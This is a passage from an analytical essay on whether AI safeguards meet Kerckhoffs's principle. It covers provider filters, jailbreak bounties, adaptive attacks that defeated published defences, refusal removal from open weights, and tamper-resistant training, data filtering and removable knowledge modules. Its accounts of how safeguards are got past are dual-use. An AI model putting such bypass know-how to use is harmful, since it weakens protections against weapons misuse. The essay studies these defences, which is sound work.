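The people who reached Mythos Preview without permission used it as customers do, by sending it requests. Keeping weights secret does not stop dangerous requests, so a provider that offers access also needs safeguards, such as filters. The provider may also keep secret how those safeguards work. The charge of obscurity fits that secrecy better than it fits secret weights, because a filter, like a cipher, has to withstand an adversary who may learn how it works.

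The safeguards do depend on the secrecy of the weights in one way. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, under one standard for misuse by customers and another for theft of the weights. Anthropic explains that a thief could run the model on other machines, out of reach of the company's monitoring and filters. This is a reason to guard the weights, but it leaves open whether the filters would still work if their design were published.

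### What a closed provider may hide

A provider can keep several parts of its safeguards from its customers:

- **Filter designs and thresholds.** A filter is usually a classifier that scores requests and answers for danger and blocks anything above a threshold.
- **System prompts.** These are standing instructions that the provider puts ahead of each customer's text, for example to rule out certain subjects.
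- **Reasoning traces.** Many models produce working text before their final answer, and it can show how a model arrived at a refusal.
- **Monitoring rules.** These decide which accounts or conversations the provider examines afterwards.

Secrecy of this kind often has other purposes. For instance, Anthropic gives customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning, partly to hinder distillation. Secrecy is security through obscurity only if the safeguard needs it to work. A clear case would be a system prompt that stopped restraining the model once users had read it.

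Anthropic has published a good deal about its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company trains them from a "constitution", a written description of what to block and allow, and includes the constitution for a version aimed at chemical weapons. To build the production filters, Anthropic sorted uses of its models into three groups: prohibited, permissible but close to a dangerous subject, and clearly harmless. It then generated example requests and answers for each group and trained the filters to tell them apart.

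*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer production system. A linear probe, a calculation on the model's internal numbers that takes little compute, screens the traffic, and a more thorough second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. The paper also reports how often the system refused requests in its first week of real use. It counts an attack as a serious failure if the attack gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the score that an unprotected model would earn.

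Anthropic keeps some details of its safeguards private. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document. The company says it removed proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and unfinished analyses. The public version gives the proportion of test requests that the filters blocked, but not the score that triggers a block, and it describes the monitoring only in outline. Anthropic also does not disclose how it applies the safeguards when another company hosts its models.

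The largest omission is the list of threats that the filters are supposed to stop, which Anthropic withholds to avoid encouraging attempts. Withholding it is not necessarily obscurity, because a list of the most promising ways to misuse AI for a biological weapon would be dangerous to publish even if the filters were perfect. But without the list, outsiders can't judge whether the filters cover the right dangers. Hall et al. point out that security engineers treat the threat model, a statement of which attacks a system should and should not withstand, as part of the system's specification. Hall et al. think AI researchers have paid less attention to the attacks a system does not cover. Anthropic does disclose some limits in general terms, saying that its protection is weaker where a small amount of advice would be enough and against routes to a weapon that it has not focused on.

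These documents describe one company's practice. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some competitors have built similar classifiers for biological weapons, but this does not establish how much those competitors disclose.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning have long argued about what a tester should assume the attacker knows. Much of their work concerns adversarial examples, inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model err. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign might lead a car's camera system to read it as a speed limit sign. By 2019 researchers had proposed many defences, and others had shown most to be ineffective soon after publication.

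Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, blamed much of this on poor testing. Citing Kerckhoffs, they advised anyone who proposes a defence to assume that the attacker has complete knowledge of how it works. They thought it unreasonable to expect the algorithm to stay secret, even if outsiders can only send it inputs and see the results. Testing with existing attacks is not enough, because they were designed for other defences. Testers have to devise adaptive attacks, which exploit what they know about the particular defence, and try as hard as they can to break it.

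Ordinary testing is likely to miss rare failures, which an adversary would deliberately look for. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure.

The 2019 guide allows a defender to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract any information about it. Fresh random noise in every calculation meets both conditions, since the attacker may know how the defender generates the noise without knowing the next value. A fixed set of numbers added to every output fails the second condition, because anyone who can predict the correct output can subtract it from the actual output and recover the secret.

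Recent work still follows this norm. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) assumes that attackers know the details of the detector, both because they could infer or steal them and because Kerckhoffs's principle calls for it. The paper states the principle more strictly than Kerckhoffs did, requiring a system to be secure even if all information about it is public, whereas Kerckhoffs allowed a secret key.

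Safeguards have done badly under such testing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences for language models, with success rates above 90% for most of them, although the original tests had found rates near zero for the majority. Researchers had already published those defences, so the attacks did not depend on leaked secrets. The original tests had not made full use of what an attacker could know. If a provider's filter has faced only uninformed attackers, its good record may be partly due to their ignorance.

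### Control over a running service

Defenders of closed models can reply that a filter is only one part of a service that the provider runs and can change. Anthropic expects people to find jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get past a model's safeguards. It worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field, and its plan is to find them quickly and close them:

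1. Classifiers check requests and answers as they pass, and block dangerous ones.
2. Slower and more powerful classifiers examine traffic afterwards, when they no longer have to keep up with the conversation.
3. Anthropic pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to watch forums and black markets for others.
4. When it learns of a jailbreak, it generates many variations and retrains the filter on them.

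Anthropic tested the last step on about 16,000 prompts people had written while attacking an earlier system. It divided them by date and trained a filter on variations of the older half. The success rate of the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions also rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

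By the standard of the 2019 guide, a filter is a much better secret than the weights of the model it protects, because a provider can replace it within days at a tiny fraction of the cost of training a large model. It does less well on the condition that attackers must not be able to extract information, since users can learn something about what it blocks from every refusal.

The plan also doesn't depend on customers being ignorant of it, except perhaps for the monitoring, since someone who knew exactly which patterns draw attention could try to avoid them. Anthropic planned to check its monitors against traffic from people seeking bounties. That would show whether the monitors detect skilled attackers, but not whether they would detect attackers who had read the monitoring rules.

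Anthropic's public challenge gave encouraging but limited results. Of 339 people who got past the filters on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, four got past them on all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and they averaged 50. Participants attacked the system from outside, as customers would, so the test was weaker than one in which attackers know every detail. The challenge also used an earlier version of the filters. Anthropic noted that its production filters were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be easier to get past.

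Anthropic can also decide whom to serve. It exempts some customers with legitimate needs from the filters after vetting them, and reserves the right to restore the filters for any of them. It can close accounts too, although the people behind the Alibaba-linked accounts soon moved to others after a ban.

With these safeguards, Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on 10–20% of days or fewer. That failure rate would be unacceptable in a cipher, but Anthropic considers it tolerable because it assumes that a person without expertise would need dozens of exchanges over weeks or months to make a weapon, so a gap of a day or two would not help much. Anthropic acknowledges that it is uncertain about this assumption. If brief advice were enough, revising the filter would come too late, because the provider cannot take back an answer.

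The plan also relies on the provider noticing each failure, but someone might find a jailbreak and tell nobody. Kerckhoffs had the same worry about armies that relied on changing their keys. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that one person would find a jailbreak long before bounty hunters and public forums did, but it has not measured this.

These measures support premise W2, that a developer who keeps the weights can control how people use the model. They also weaken O3, the premise that closed-model developers rely mainly on secret weights to prevent harm. Secret weights are necessary, since Anthropic warns in its policy that its safeguard tests might be impossible to pass if it released them. But developers also rely heavily on people and programs that monitor the service and change it.

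### A closed deployment that meets the principle

A provider could follow Kerckhoffs's principle without publishing any model. It would disclose what its filters look for, how it trained them, how the stages fit together and what happens to accounts that its monitors flag. It would then invite outsiders to attack the system with that knowledge, an approach that Google DeepMind's safety plan suggests for the company's own testers. The only remaining secrets would be the weights of the model and its filters, staff credentials and customers' account keys. The provider can protect all of these with access controls and can cheaply replace any of them except the main model's weights.

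Hall et al. describe how security researchers came, over decades, to favour coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw reports it privately, gives the owner time to repair it and then publishes. During those decades, companies often threatened people who reported flaws. Hall et al. see AI developers repeating the early part of that history. The terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find vulnerabilities, and developers have instructed some researchers to remove parts of their findings. A provider that wanted informed testing would have to change those terms as well as invite tests.

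Anthropic already does much of this. It has published the general design of its filters, pays people to try to break them, and reports the results, including unflattering ones. But it discloses too little about its monitoring and the threats it has in mind, and outsiders cannot tell how well the filters would work against someone who had read the unredacted report.

Following Kerckhoffs's principle by publishing a filter's design would let customers, governments and rival researchers see how much protection they were getting. It would not strengthen a weak filter, just as publication would not have lengthened TEA1's key. Publication would help people trying to get past the filter, so a provider that could not repair flaws quickly might reasonably hesitate to publish.

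### Classifiers with a secret key

Some researchers have tried Kerckhoffs's own remedy and put the secret into a key. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed a classifier whose design is public but which scrambles every image before examining it. In their notation,

answer = *D*(*P*(*x*, *k*))

where *x* is the image, *k* is the secret key, *P* rearranges the pixels in an order that the key determines, and *D* is an ordinary classifier. The classifier learns from images scrambled with the same key, so it can still recognise them. An attacker who doesn't know the order has trouble working out which small changes to the original image will mislead it. The images in the tests had 784 pixels, which can be put in about 10¹⁹³⁰ different orders.

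The researchers ran four standard attacks on 1,000 test images from each of two collections. The table gives the percentage that the classifiers got wrong.

| Images | No key, unaltered | No key, attacked | Key, unaltered | Key, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1% | 92–100% | 1.4–3% | 9–18% |
| Pictures of clothing | 7.5–8.6% | 61–100% | 11.2–11.5% | 12–28% |

The key made the classifiers slightly worse at ordinary classification but much harder to fool. But the result depends on the attacker never seeing inside the system. Taran and colleagues wrote that anyone who could observe the scrambled image could easily discover the key, and they assumed that the classifier would run on a protected server or chip. They also wanted each classifier to have its own key, so each self-driving car, for example, would have a separately trained system.

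*The Taboo Trap* (2018) describes a program that detects adversarial inputs using the equivalent of a key. A vendor could sell versions with different keys to the mass market and to industry, so that an attack developed on the mass-market version would fail on the industrial one. The defender could also change the key after an attack, though in the scheme of *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), this requires retraining the model.

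Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) later defeated an existing keyed defence in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, assuming that the attacker had the classifier's weights but not its key. They concluded that using cryptographic principles in a design is not in itself enough to prevent efficient attacks. Their own design uses a secret 64-bit number to determine how the system re-encodes each image. It held up better in their tests, but they said only that it hinders attacks and declined to call it robust.

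MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) report in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* that the earlier kind of defence classified 66.95% of images correctly under the attacks its designers had considered, but only 10.06% against an attacker who knew the method and had to guess the key. Their replacement uses several keys and picks one at random for each image. It classified about 70% of images correctly against an attacker with the same knowledge, although its accuracy on unaltered images was about 72%, compared with 80% for the same classifier without a key. They said the method needed further testing against adaptive attacks.

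With a good cipher, a nearly right key is useless. But two classifiers trained with different keys learn to recognise the same things, and an input that misleads one often misleads the other. The huge number of possible keys is therefore a poor measure of their security.

Recent papers have been more careful. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) protects a model's weights from tampering by secretly rearranging them. Sixty-four channels, the parallel streams of numbers inside a network, can be ordered in more than 10⁸⁹ ways. But the paper acknowledges that an attacker might recover rough groupings from statistics, and says that the method makes attacks harder but is not "a standalone cryptographic defense." *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) tests its detector against an attacker who knows the whole design except for a secret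 string of bits, and who makes informed guesses about how the defender chose the string.

These studies mostly involve image classifiers, many of them small, so they don't show how well a keyed filter for a language model would work. But they give a provider little reason to expect that it could publish everything about a filter except a short key and still be secure, as users of AES can. Its safeguards would still need the control over the service that Anthropic's plan relies on.

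### Does publishing a metric invite gaming?

Suppose a provider sends an account for human review after 20 flagged requests in a day. If it publishes that number, a careful misuser will stop at 19. Hall, Mundahl and Park relate this problem to Goodhart's law, the economic adage that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. AI systems depend on such measures at every stage, from early training to the guardrails added later, so disclosing them could make the system worse at its job. They write that this idea "does not have a good analogue in security research." The AES cipher, for example, works as well after publication as before.

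They don't conclude that developers should hide their metrics. Without the metrics, a description of a system is likely to be seriously incomplete, and people who look for bias in a model need to know what its developer optimized it for.

Kerckhoffs's principle still offers some guidance on thresholds. By Shannon's reasoning, a secret threshold counts as part of the key, and one with 1,000 plausible settings adds only about ten bits. Users also learn a little about it from every refusal. But the provider can easily change a threshold, and could set different ones for different accounts. A hidden threshold or monitoring rule is therefore reasonable as an extra layer of protection on top of a filter that would work without it. This does not justify hiding the filter's general design or test results, since publishing those gives a misuser no number to stay below.

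Test questions are harder to handle. Anthropic reported that its filters blocked 64.6% of the questions in WMDP and 72.3% of those in the Virology Capabilities Test, two tests of hazardous knowledge that outside researchers created. Anthropic did not aim for 100%, because the creators had left out the questions most directly relevant to making weapons, for fear of spreading dangerous information. The filters blocked every question from Anthropic's own unpublished biology trial. Outsiders therefore cannot check the most informative result. An independent auditor could see the private questions and the thresholds under a confidentiality agreement. Customers would have to trust the auditor, much as buyers of TETRA radios had to trust the experts who evaluated the secret ciphers for ETSI.

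## Can a safeguard survive publication of the weights?

Filters, monitors and account bans work only while the provider runs the model itself. Once a developer publishes the weights, the only safeguards left are those trained into them. Kerckhoffs wanted a system that could fall into the enemy's hands without harm. A safeguard in an open-weight model therefore meets his principle only if it still works against people who have the weights, know how the developer built the safeguard, and can experiment on their copies in private.

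Microsoft and Nvidia, which led the July letter in favour of openness, share Amodei's doubt that current safeguards pass this test. In joint guidance, they warn that anyone who holds the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour. They write that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

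### Why refusals don't hold

To make a model refuse dangerous requests, a developer continues training it on examples of such requests paired with refusals. This changes how the model responds but removes little of what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more training can bring the hidden abilities back. The weights contain both the refusal behavior and the underlying knowledge, and anyone who has them can retrain the model.

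Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the weights slightly after the model has processed a batch of examples. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues write in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that ordinary refusal training breaks down after a handful of steps. Some users weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. *Beyond the Binary* warns that small, seemingly harmless changes can do this and that standard tests often miss it.

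Removing refusals has become common. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models with refusals removed by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing refusals once took a senior data scientist and that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* later put the number of listings above 8,000.

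These are counts of listings, and one popular model can have many altered versions, so they are weak evidence of how many people use such models or what they use them for. Usage is hard to track because the models run on users' own computers. NPR found reports of interest from extremists and fraudsters, but also of legitimate uses in security research and police simulations. The developer of one removal tool objected that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable.

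### What this implies about closed models

Refusals in closed-weight models come from the same kind of training, so they would presumably fail in the same way if the weights leaked. A critic can conclude that these refusals are only as strong as the secrecy of the weights. On this view, a closed developer that counts its model's refusals as protection is relying on a secret, as premise O3 says, and can't replace that secret after a leak.

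Defenders of withholding can accept all of this and reply that every cipher also fails once the enemy has the key, and that sound security always depends on some secret. If nothing else can yet stop the holder of a dangerous model from retraining it, then keeping the weights secret is a legitimate security measure.

The critic is right about refusals, though closed providers also run filters that do not depend on the model refusing. But the criticism gives no reason to publish the weights. An army that discovered its cipher depended on a secret design needed a better cipher, and publishing the old design before it had one would have exposed its dispatches. The defenders' reply applies only to models dangerous enough to satisfy W1, and it will no longer hold if someone builds a safeguard that works in published weights.

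### How much resistance is enough?

No safeguard can stop an adversary with unlimited resources, who could train a dangerous model from scratch. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who can change the weights at will but won't use a significant fraction of the computing power it took to train the model. Kerckhoffs made a similar allowance when he required a cipher to be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.

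*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls a safeguard durable if people cannot remove it by modifying the weights, or can do so only with significantly more difficulty. The paper recommends the approach that testers take to household safes. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer who claims that a safeguard resists every kind of tampering has to test it against every change someone might make to the weights. Otherwise, the developer should state which attacks the safeguard withstands.

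In one respect, comparing safeguards to protections against burglary makes them look stronger than they are. A burglar has to worry about the owner coming home, but someone who has downloaded a model has as long as they like, so the computing and data an attack needs are better measures of its difficulty than time. The attack also has to succeed only once, because whoever removes a safeguard can publish the altered weights for everyone else to use for free. A safeguard that defeats 99% of attackers may therefore protect nobody if one of the others shares the result.

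### Training a model to resist retraining

Tamirisa and colleagues developed a method called TAR, which makes the model rehearse attacks before release. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard that scrambles the model's internal representation of hazardous text. Training then repeats the following cycle 750 times:

1. Simulate attackers who retrain copies of the model for 64 steps.
2. Measure how much hazardous knowledge the attacked copies have recovered.
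3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attacks would recover less, while penalising any loss of general ability.

In mathematical terms, the developer looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ₁ · average of *S*(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · *R*(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. *S* is low if the attacked model still lacks the hazardous knowledge, and *R* is low if the model has kept its other abilities. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims.

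The choice of *S* mattered a great deal. Earlier researchers had tried to maximise the attacker's prediction errors. When Tamirisa's team did this, the model learned to produce huge errors during the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They had more success rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked model spread its guesses evenly over the possible next words.

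They tested TAR on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that Anthropic also used to test its filters. Each question has four answers to choose from, so guessing scores 25%. The team ran 26 different attacks in biosecurity and 24 in each of the other two subjects, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of questions the models answered correctly, with averages over the attacks.

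| Subject | No safeguard | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | Best earlier method, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

Earlier methods lost most of their effect under attack, while TAR kept scores close to chance. But TAR lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After retraining, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

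Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Google then tested the published TAR model and another defence, RepNoise. They used only the kinds of attack that the designers had claimed the defences could resist, yet small changes in the set-up gave drastically different results. Rerunning nearly the same attack with different random choices was sometimes enough to defeat either defence. RepNoise's designers had switched off all randomness in their test, so they had in effect repeated a single attack. An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of retraining, but the revised version, which cites the Princeton test, claims hundreds.

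Qi and colleagues allow that such methods may still make attacks harder in some cases, and that researchers may improve them. Tamirisa's team had itself found that TAR was vulnerable to some forms of retraining not covered in the model's training. O'Brien and colleagues later left TAR out of their comparisons because it was delicate and took a lot of computation, and because other researchers had found that it damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

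### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Both refusal training and TAR try to suppress something the model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried instead to keep the model from learning it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats.

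Their filter has two stages. A program flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list taken from hazardous biology papers, and passes the other 91.58% of the main training documents without further checks. A classifier then judges the flagged documents. The whole process uses less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers dropped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. They saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

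The researchers then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of biological text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but the same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts how a trained model handles harmful subjects.

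Of the approaches described here, filtering comes closest to Kerckhoffs's principle. The developer can publish the weights and explain exactly how the filter worked, because the protection does not rely on hiding anything in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the removed documents as a precaution. An attacker has to supply the missing knowledge and pay to train the model on it.

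The attacks in their experiment used little computing power. Each took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and its 305 million tokens were under 0.06% of the 550 billion the model was trained on. A criminal group could afford far more. The researchers acknowledge that such tests cannot establish how a model would fare against the strongest possible attack. Their models were also small and not competitive with other open models of their size, so the results are promising for larger models but don't guarantee the same resistance.

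Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a way to increase the amount of text a model needs to relearn a subject. While training a model on filtered text, they repeatedly pushed it away from the unwanted subject, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) similarly aims to prepare a model before release to resist learning a skill it does not yet have.

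### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering removes knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers. To serve them too, a developer would have to train a second model, which is prohibitively expensive for the largest models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), by a team mostly from AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, proposes a cheaper way. It appeals to least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, by which each user should have only the permissions a task requires.

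Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject. Whenever the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module learns from it, while the rest of the model learns only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Virology knowledge therefore collects mainly in its module. The output of each layer is a sum:

output = core(*x*) + *m*₁ · module₁(*x*) + *m*₂ · module₂(*x*) + …

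Here *x* is the layer's input, and each *m* is 1 if the developer keeps that module and 0 if they remove it. With four modules, a single training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

The main test used models of about 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Roland and colleagues scored each model by the fraction of training an ordinary model needed to predict text on the subject equally well. A score of 1 matches the fully trained model, and an ideal removal would score 0. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and better than filtering when the researchers had labelled only half of the training text by subject. In that case, GRAM scored 0.60 on the deleted subjects, against 0.85 for filtering, because a module that has begun to specialise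 also absorbs similar unlabelled text.

Even 0.60 is far from 0, partly because a model can predict much of a virology paper from general knowledge of language. Removal improved as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but Roland and colleagues caution that this improvement is relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones. If that continues, a very large model with its virology module removed might do better at virology than a small model that kept the module.

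The simulated attackers had about half a million tokens of text on each subject, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, though the models they attacked were smaller. GRAM resisted them about as well as filtering did, while knowledge that another method had suppressed after training mostly came back. Roland and colleagues expect attackers with far more data or computing to recover part of the knowledge even from filtered models. They don't know how GRAM would interact with the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant.

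The GRAM researchers suggest that a developer could delete a model's sensitive modules before publishing its weights. Amodei had this research in mind in his July reply. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

### Would a withheld module be a key?

If a developer published the core of such a model and reserved the virology module for vetted laboratories, the arrangement would resemble Kerckhoffs's, since most of the system would be public and the secret would be much smaller. In the main experiment, each module had 49.2 million parameters, about 6% as many as the whole model.

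The module would still make a poor key. At 8 bits per parameter it would take up 49 megabytes, about 1.5 million times the size of a 256-bit key, yet it would be much easier to steal than a whole model. Even over a one-megabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy it out in under seven minutes. For a trillion-parameter model, a module of the same proportion would take about six days. The thief could then attach the module to any published copy of the core, and the developer could not recall those copies or make them reject it.

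Attackers may not need the original module, because they could train a replacement on published virology papers. A replacement might be good enough even if it were worse than the original. Keeping the module secret therefore protects the knowledge only to the extent that training a replacement is difficult.

A withheld module is better understood as part of the message. The developer would keep the dangerous part of the model under access control and publish the rest. Schemes that lock some of a published model's abilities behind a short key leave those abilities in the file for an attacker to work on, but a withheld module is not in the file at all. The arrangement would also narrow the dispute between O5 and W6, the premises about whether outsiders need the weights to examine a model, because outsiders could study the published core directly, though not the part most likely to cause harm.

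### What removal cannot cover

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use that knowledge if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues, with an AI model's help, wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers. They asked each question with and without the relevant summary, and the filtered models did well when given it. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the summaries, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

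O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper could simply read it, so the model may add little. This is reassuring when the person needs a single fact, but less so when they need help understanding a paper or combining several. A filtered model's ability to use papers it is given is a weakness here, but it could also be useful to a closed provider, which could connect the model to a database of sensitive research only when serving trusted users.

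Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers filtered toxic or generally harmful text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs specific documents to learn how a pathogen spreads, but can become rude or overly compliant without them. If so, filtering cannot stop users from removing a model's refusals.

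Attackers may skip retraining if an easier method works. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, criticises recent research for concentrating on resistance to retraining, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal calculations much more easily. CBS News reports that the security firm Mindgard got past the refusals of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 in a week and obtained instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard said it told Moonshot and got no reply.

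The hardest problem may be that some dangerous abilities overlap with ordinary ones. Roland and colleagues warn that there may be no way to separate them cleanly. Dangerous knowledge in biology is easier to separate, since much of it comes from a small, specialised literature. Hacking is harder to separate if Nathan Lambert is right that it consists mostly of coding skill. The cybersecurity module in the GRAM experiment learned from cybersecurity research papers, while ordinary code stayed in the general training data. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting such papers, but the researchers did not test whether it became worse at finding flaws in software. On present evidence, a developer could make a better case for publishing a model with its virology knowledge removed than for publishing one whose hacking ability has supposedly been removed.

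## When does keeping something secret help defenders more than attackers?

No safeguard yet works reliably once a model's weights are published, so a developer with a dangerous model has to compare how much publication would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. Publishing a good cipher's design helps defenders more, because attackers gain almost nothing from it without the key. Publishing other secrets can help attackers more.

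### Swire's model of disclosure

Computer security specialists say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Peter Swire is a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, a mailing-list post announcing his article on the subject, Swire (2004) wrote that both clichés are often wrong.

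According to the synopsis in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the article sorts secrets by two effects of disclosing them. Disclosure may help attackers by pointing out a weakness they would have missed. It may also help defenders by showing them how to repair the weakness, or by alerting more of them to it. Combining the two effects gives four cases:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
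|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

A cipher's design belongs in the open-source case and a minefield's position in the military case, since revealing the position would tell the enemy a great deal and outsiders could do little to improve the minefield.

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft, explains why openness so often suits computer security. Swire gives the example of a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but one who survives will step around it next time and can tell his friends. How well the pit works therefore depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and how easily they share what they learn. Hackers can probe a firewall thousands of times with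 little effort and post the results online, so hidden traps in computer systems soon stop working. Passwords and keys stay secret even in Swire's most open systems.

Swire described two ways a defender can keep the benefit of surprise. One is to dig new pits and fill in old ones at unpredictable times, so that every attack is like the first. The other is to use hidden cameras, because an intruder may come and go without learning that they exist.

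### Where weights fall in the model

Swire was writing about information that describes a defence. Published weights contain such information, since anyone can study how the model refuses requests, but they are also a working tool that attackers can use against other people and defenders can use to find flaws first. A model with serious hacking ability greatly helps both groups, so it falls under information sharing, where neither slogan settles whether to publish. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to selected organisations fits that case, because the aim was to help defenders without helping everyone.

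Swire's questions about repeated attacks give different answers for each thing a developer might hide:

- **The safeguards of a hosted model.** Users can try many requests cheaply, learn from each refusal and tell others what worked. But the provider sees the attempts and can change the filter between them, as Swire's defender moves his pits. Monitoring rules are more like his cameras.
- **The safeguards inside published weights.** Attackers can try as often as they like in private, and the defence never changes. Hiding how such a safeguard works therefore adds very little.
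- **The weights themselves.** A thief has to get into a guarded network, where a failed attempt may alert the staff. A single success, however, lets the thief share the whole secret with everyone.

In *Security & Obscurity* (2004), the security researcher Dave Aitel objected to Swire's article, arguing that people who look for flaws in a program run it on their own machines, where they control it entirely and can restart it as often as they wish. Swire replied that sometimes the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker has no continuous access. Aitel's description fits an open-weight model, while Swire's exception fits a closed, hosted one. Aitel also thought the article untestable and its analogies worthless. Swire does rank his factors only as high or low, so they help to organise an argument about weights but can't measure anything.

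Another reply, *Security by Obscurity*, from Princeton's technology policy centre CITP, argues that Kerckhoffs's principle is advice about which secrets to rely on, not a rule against having them. Armies rely on worse secrets than keys when they have no alternative. They can't encrypt a troopship, so they have to hide its route. A developer that withholds a dangerous model could make the same argument for keeping its weights secret, but only until someone builds a safeguard that works without secrecy.

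### Anderson's equivalence result

Swire left open how much attackers and defenders each gain from disclosure. For software, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that, under standard assumptions, both gain equally, so whether a system is open or closed makes no difference in the long run.

The result comes from the theory of how software becomes more reliable as people test it. Testers find the most obvious bugs first, and each later bug takes longer to find. In a large system, the chance *E* that the next hour of searching turns up a security flaw is roughly

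*E* ≈ *K* / *t*

where *t* is the number of hours of testing so far, with every bug repaired as soon as someone finds it, and *K* depends on the initial quality of the code.

Suppose *K* is 10 and testers have spent 10,000 hours on an open system. An attacker then has a 10/10,000, or 0.1%, chance of finding a flaw in each hour, and needs about 1,000 hours to find one.

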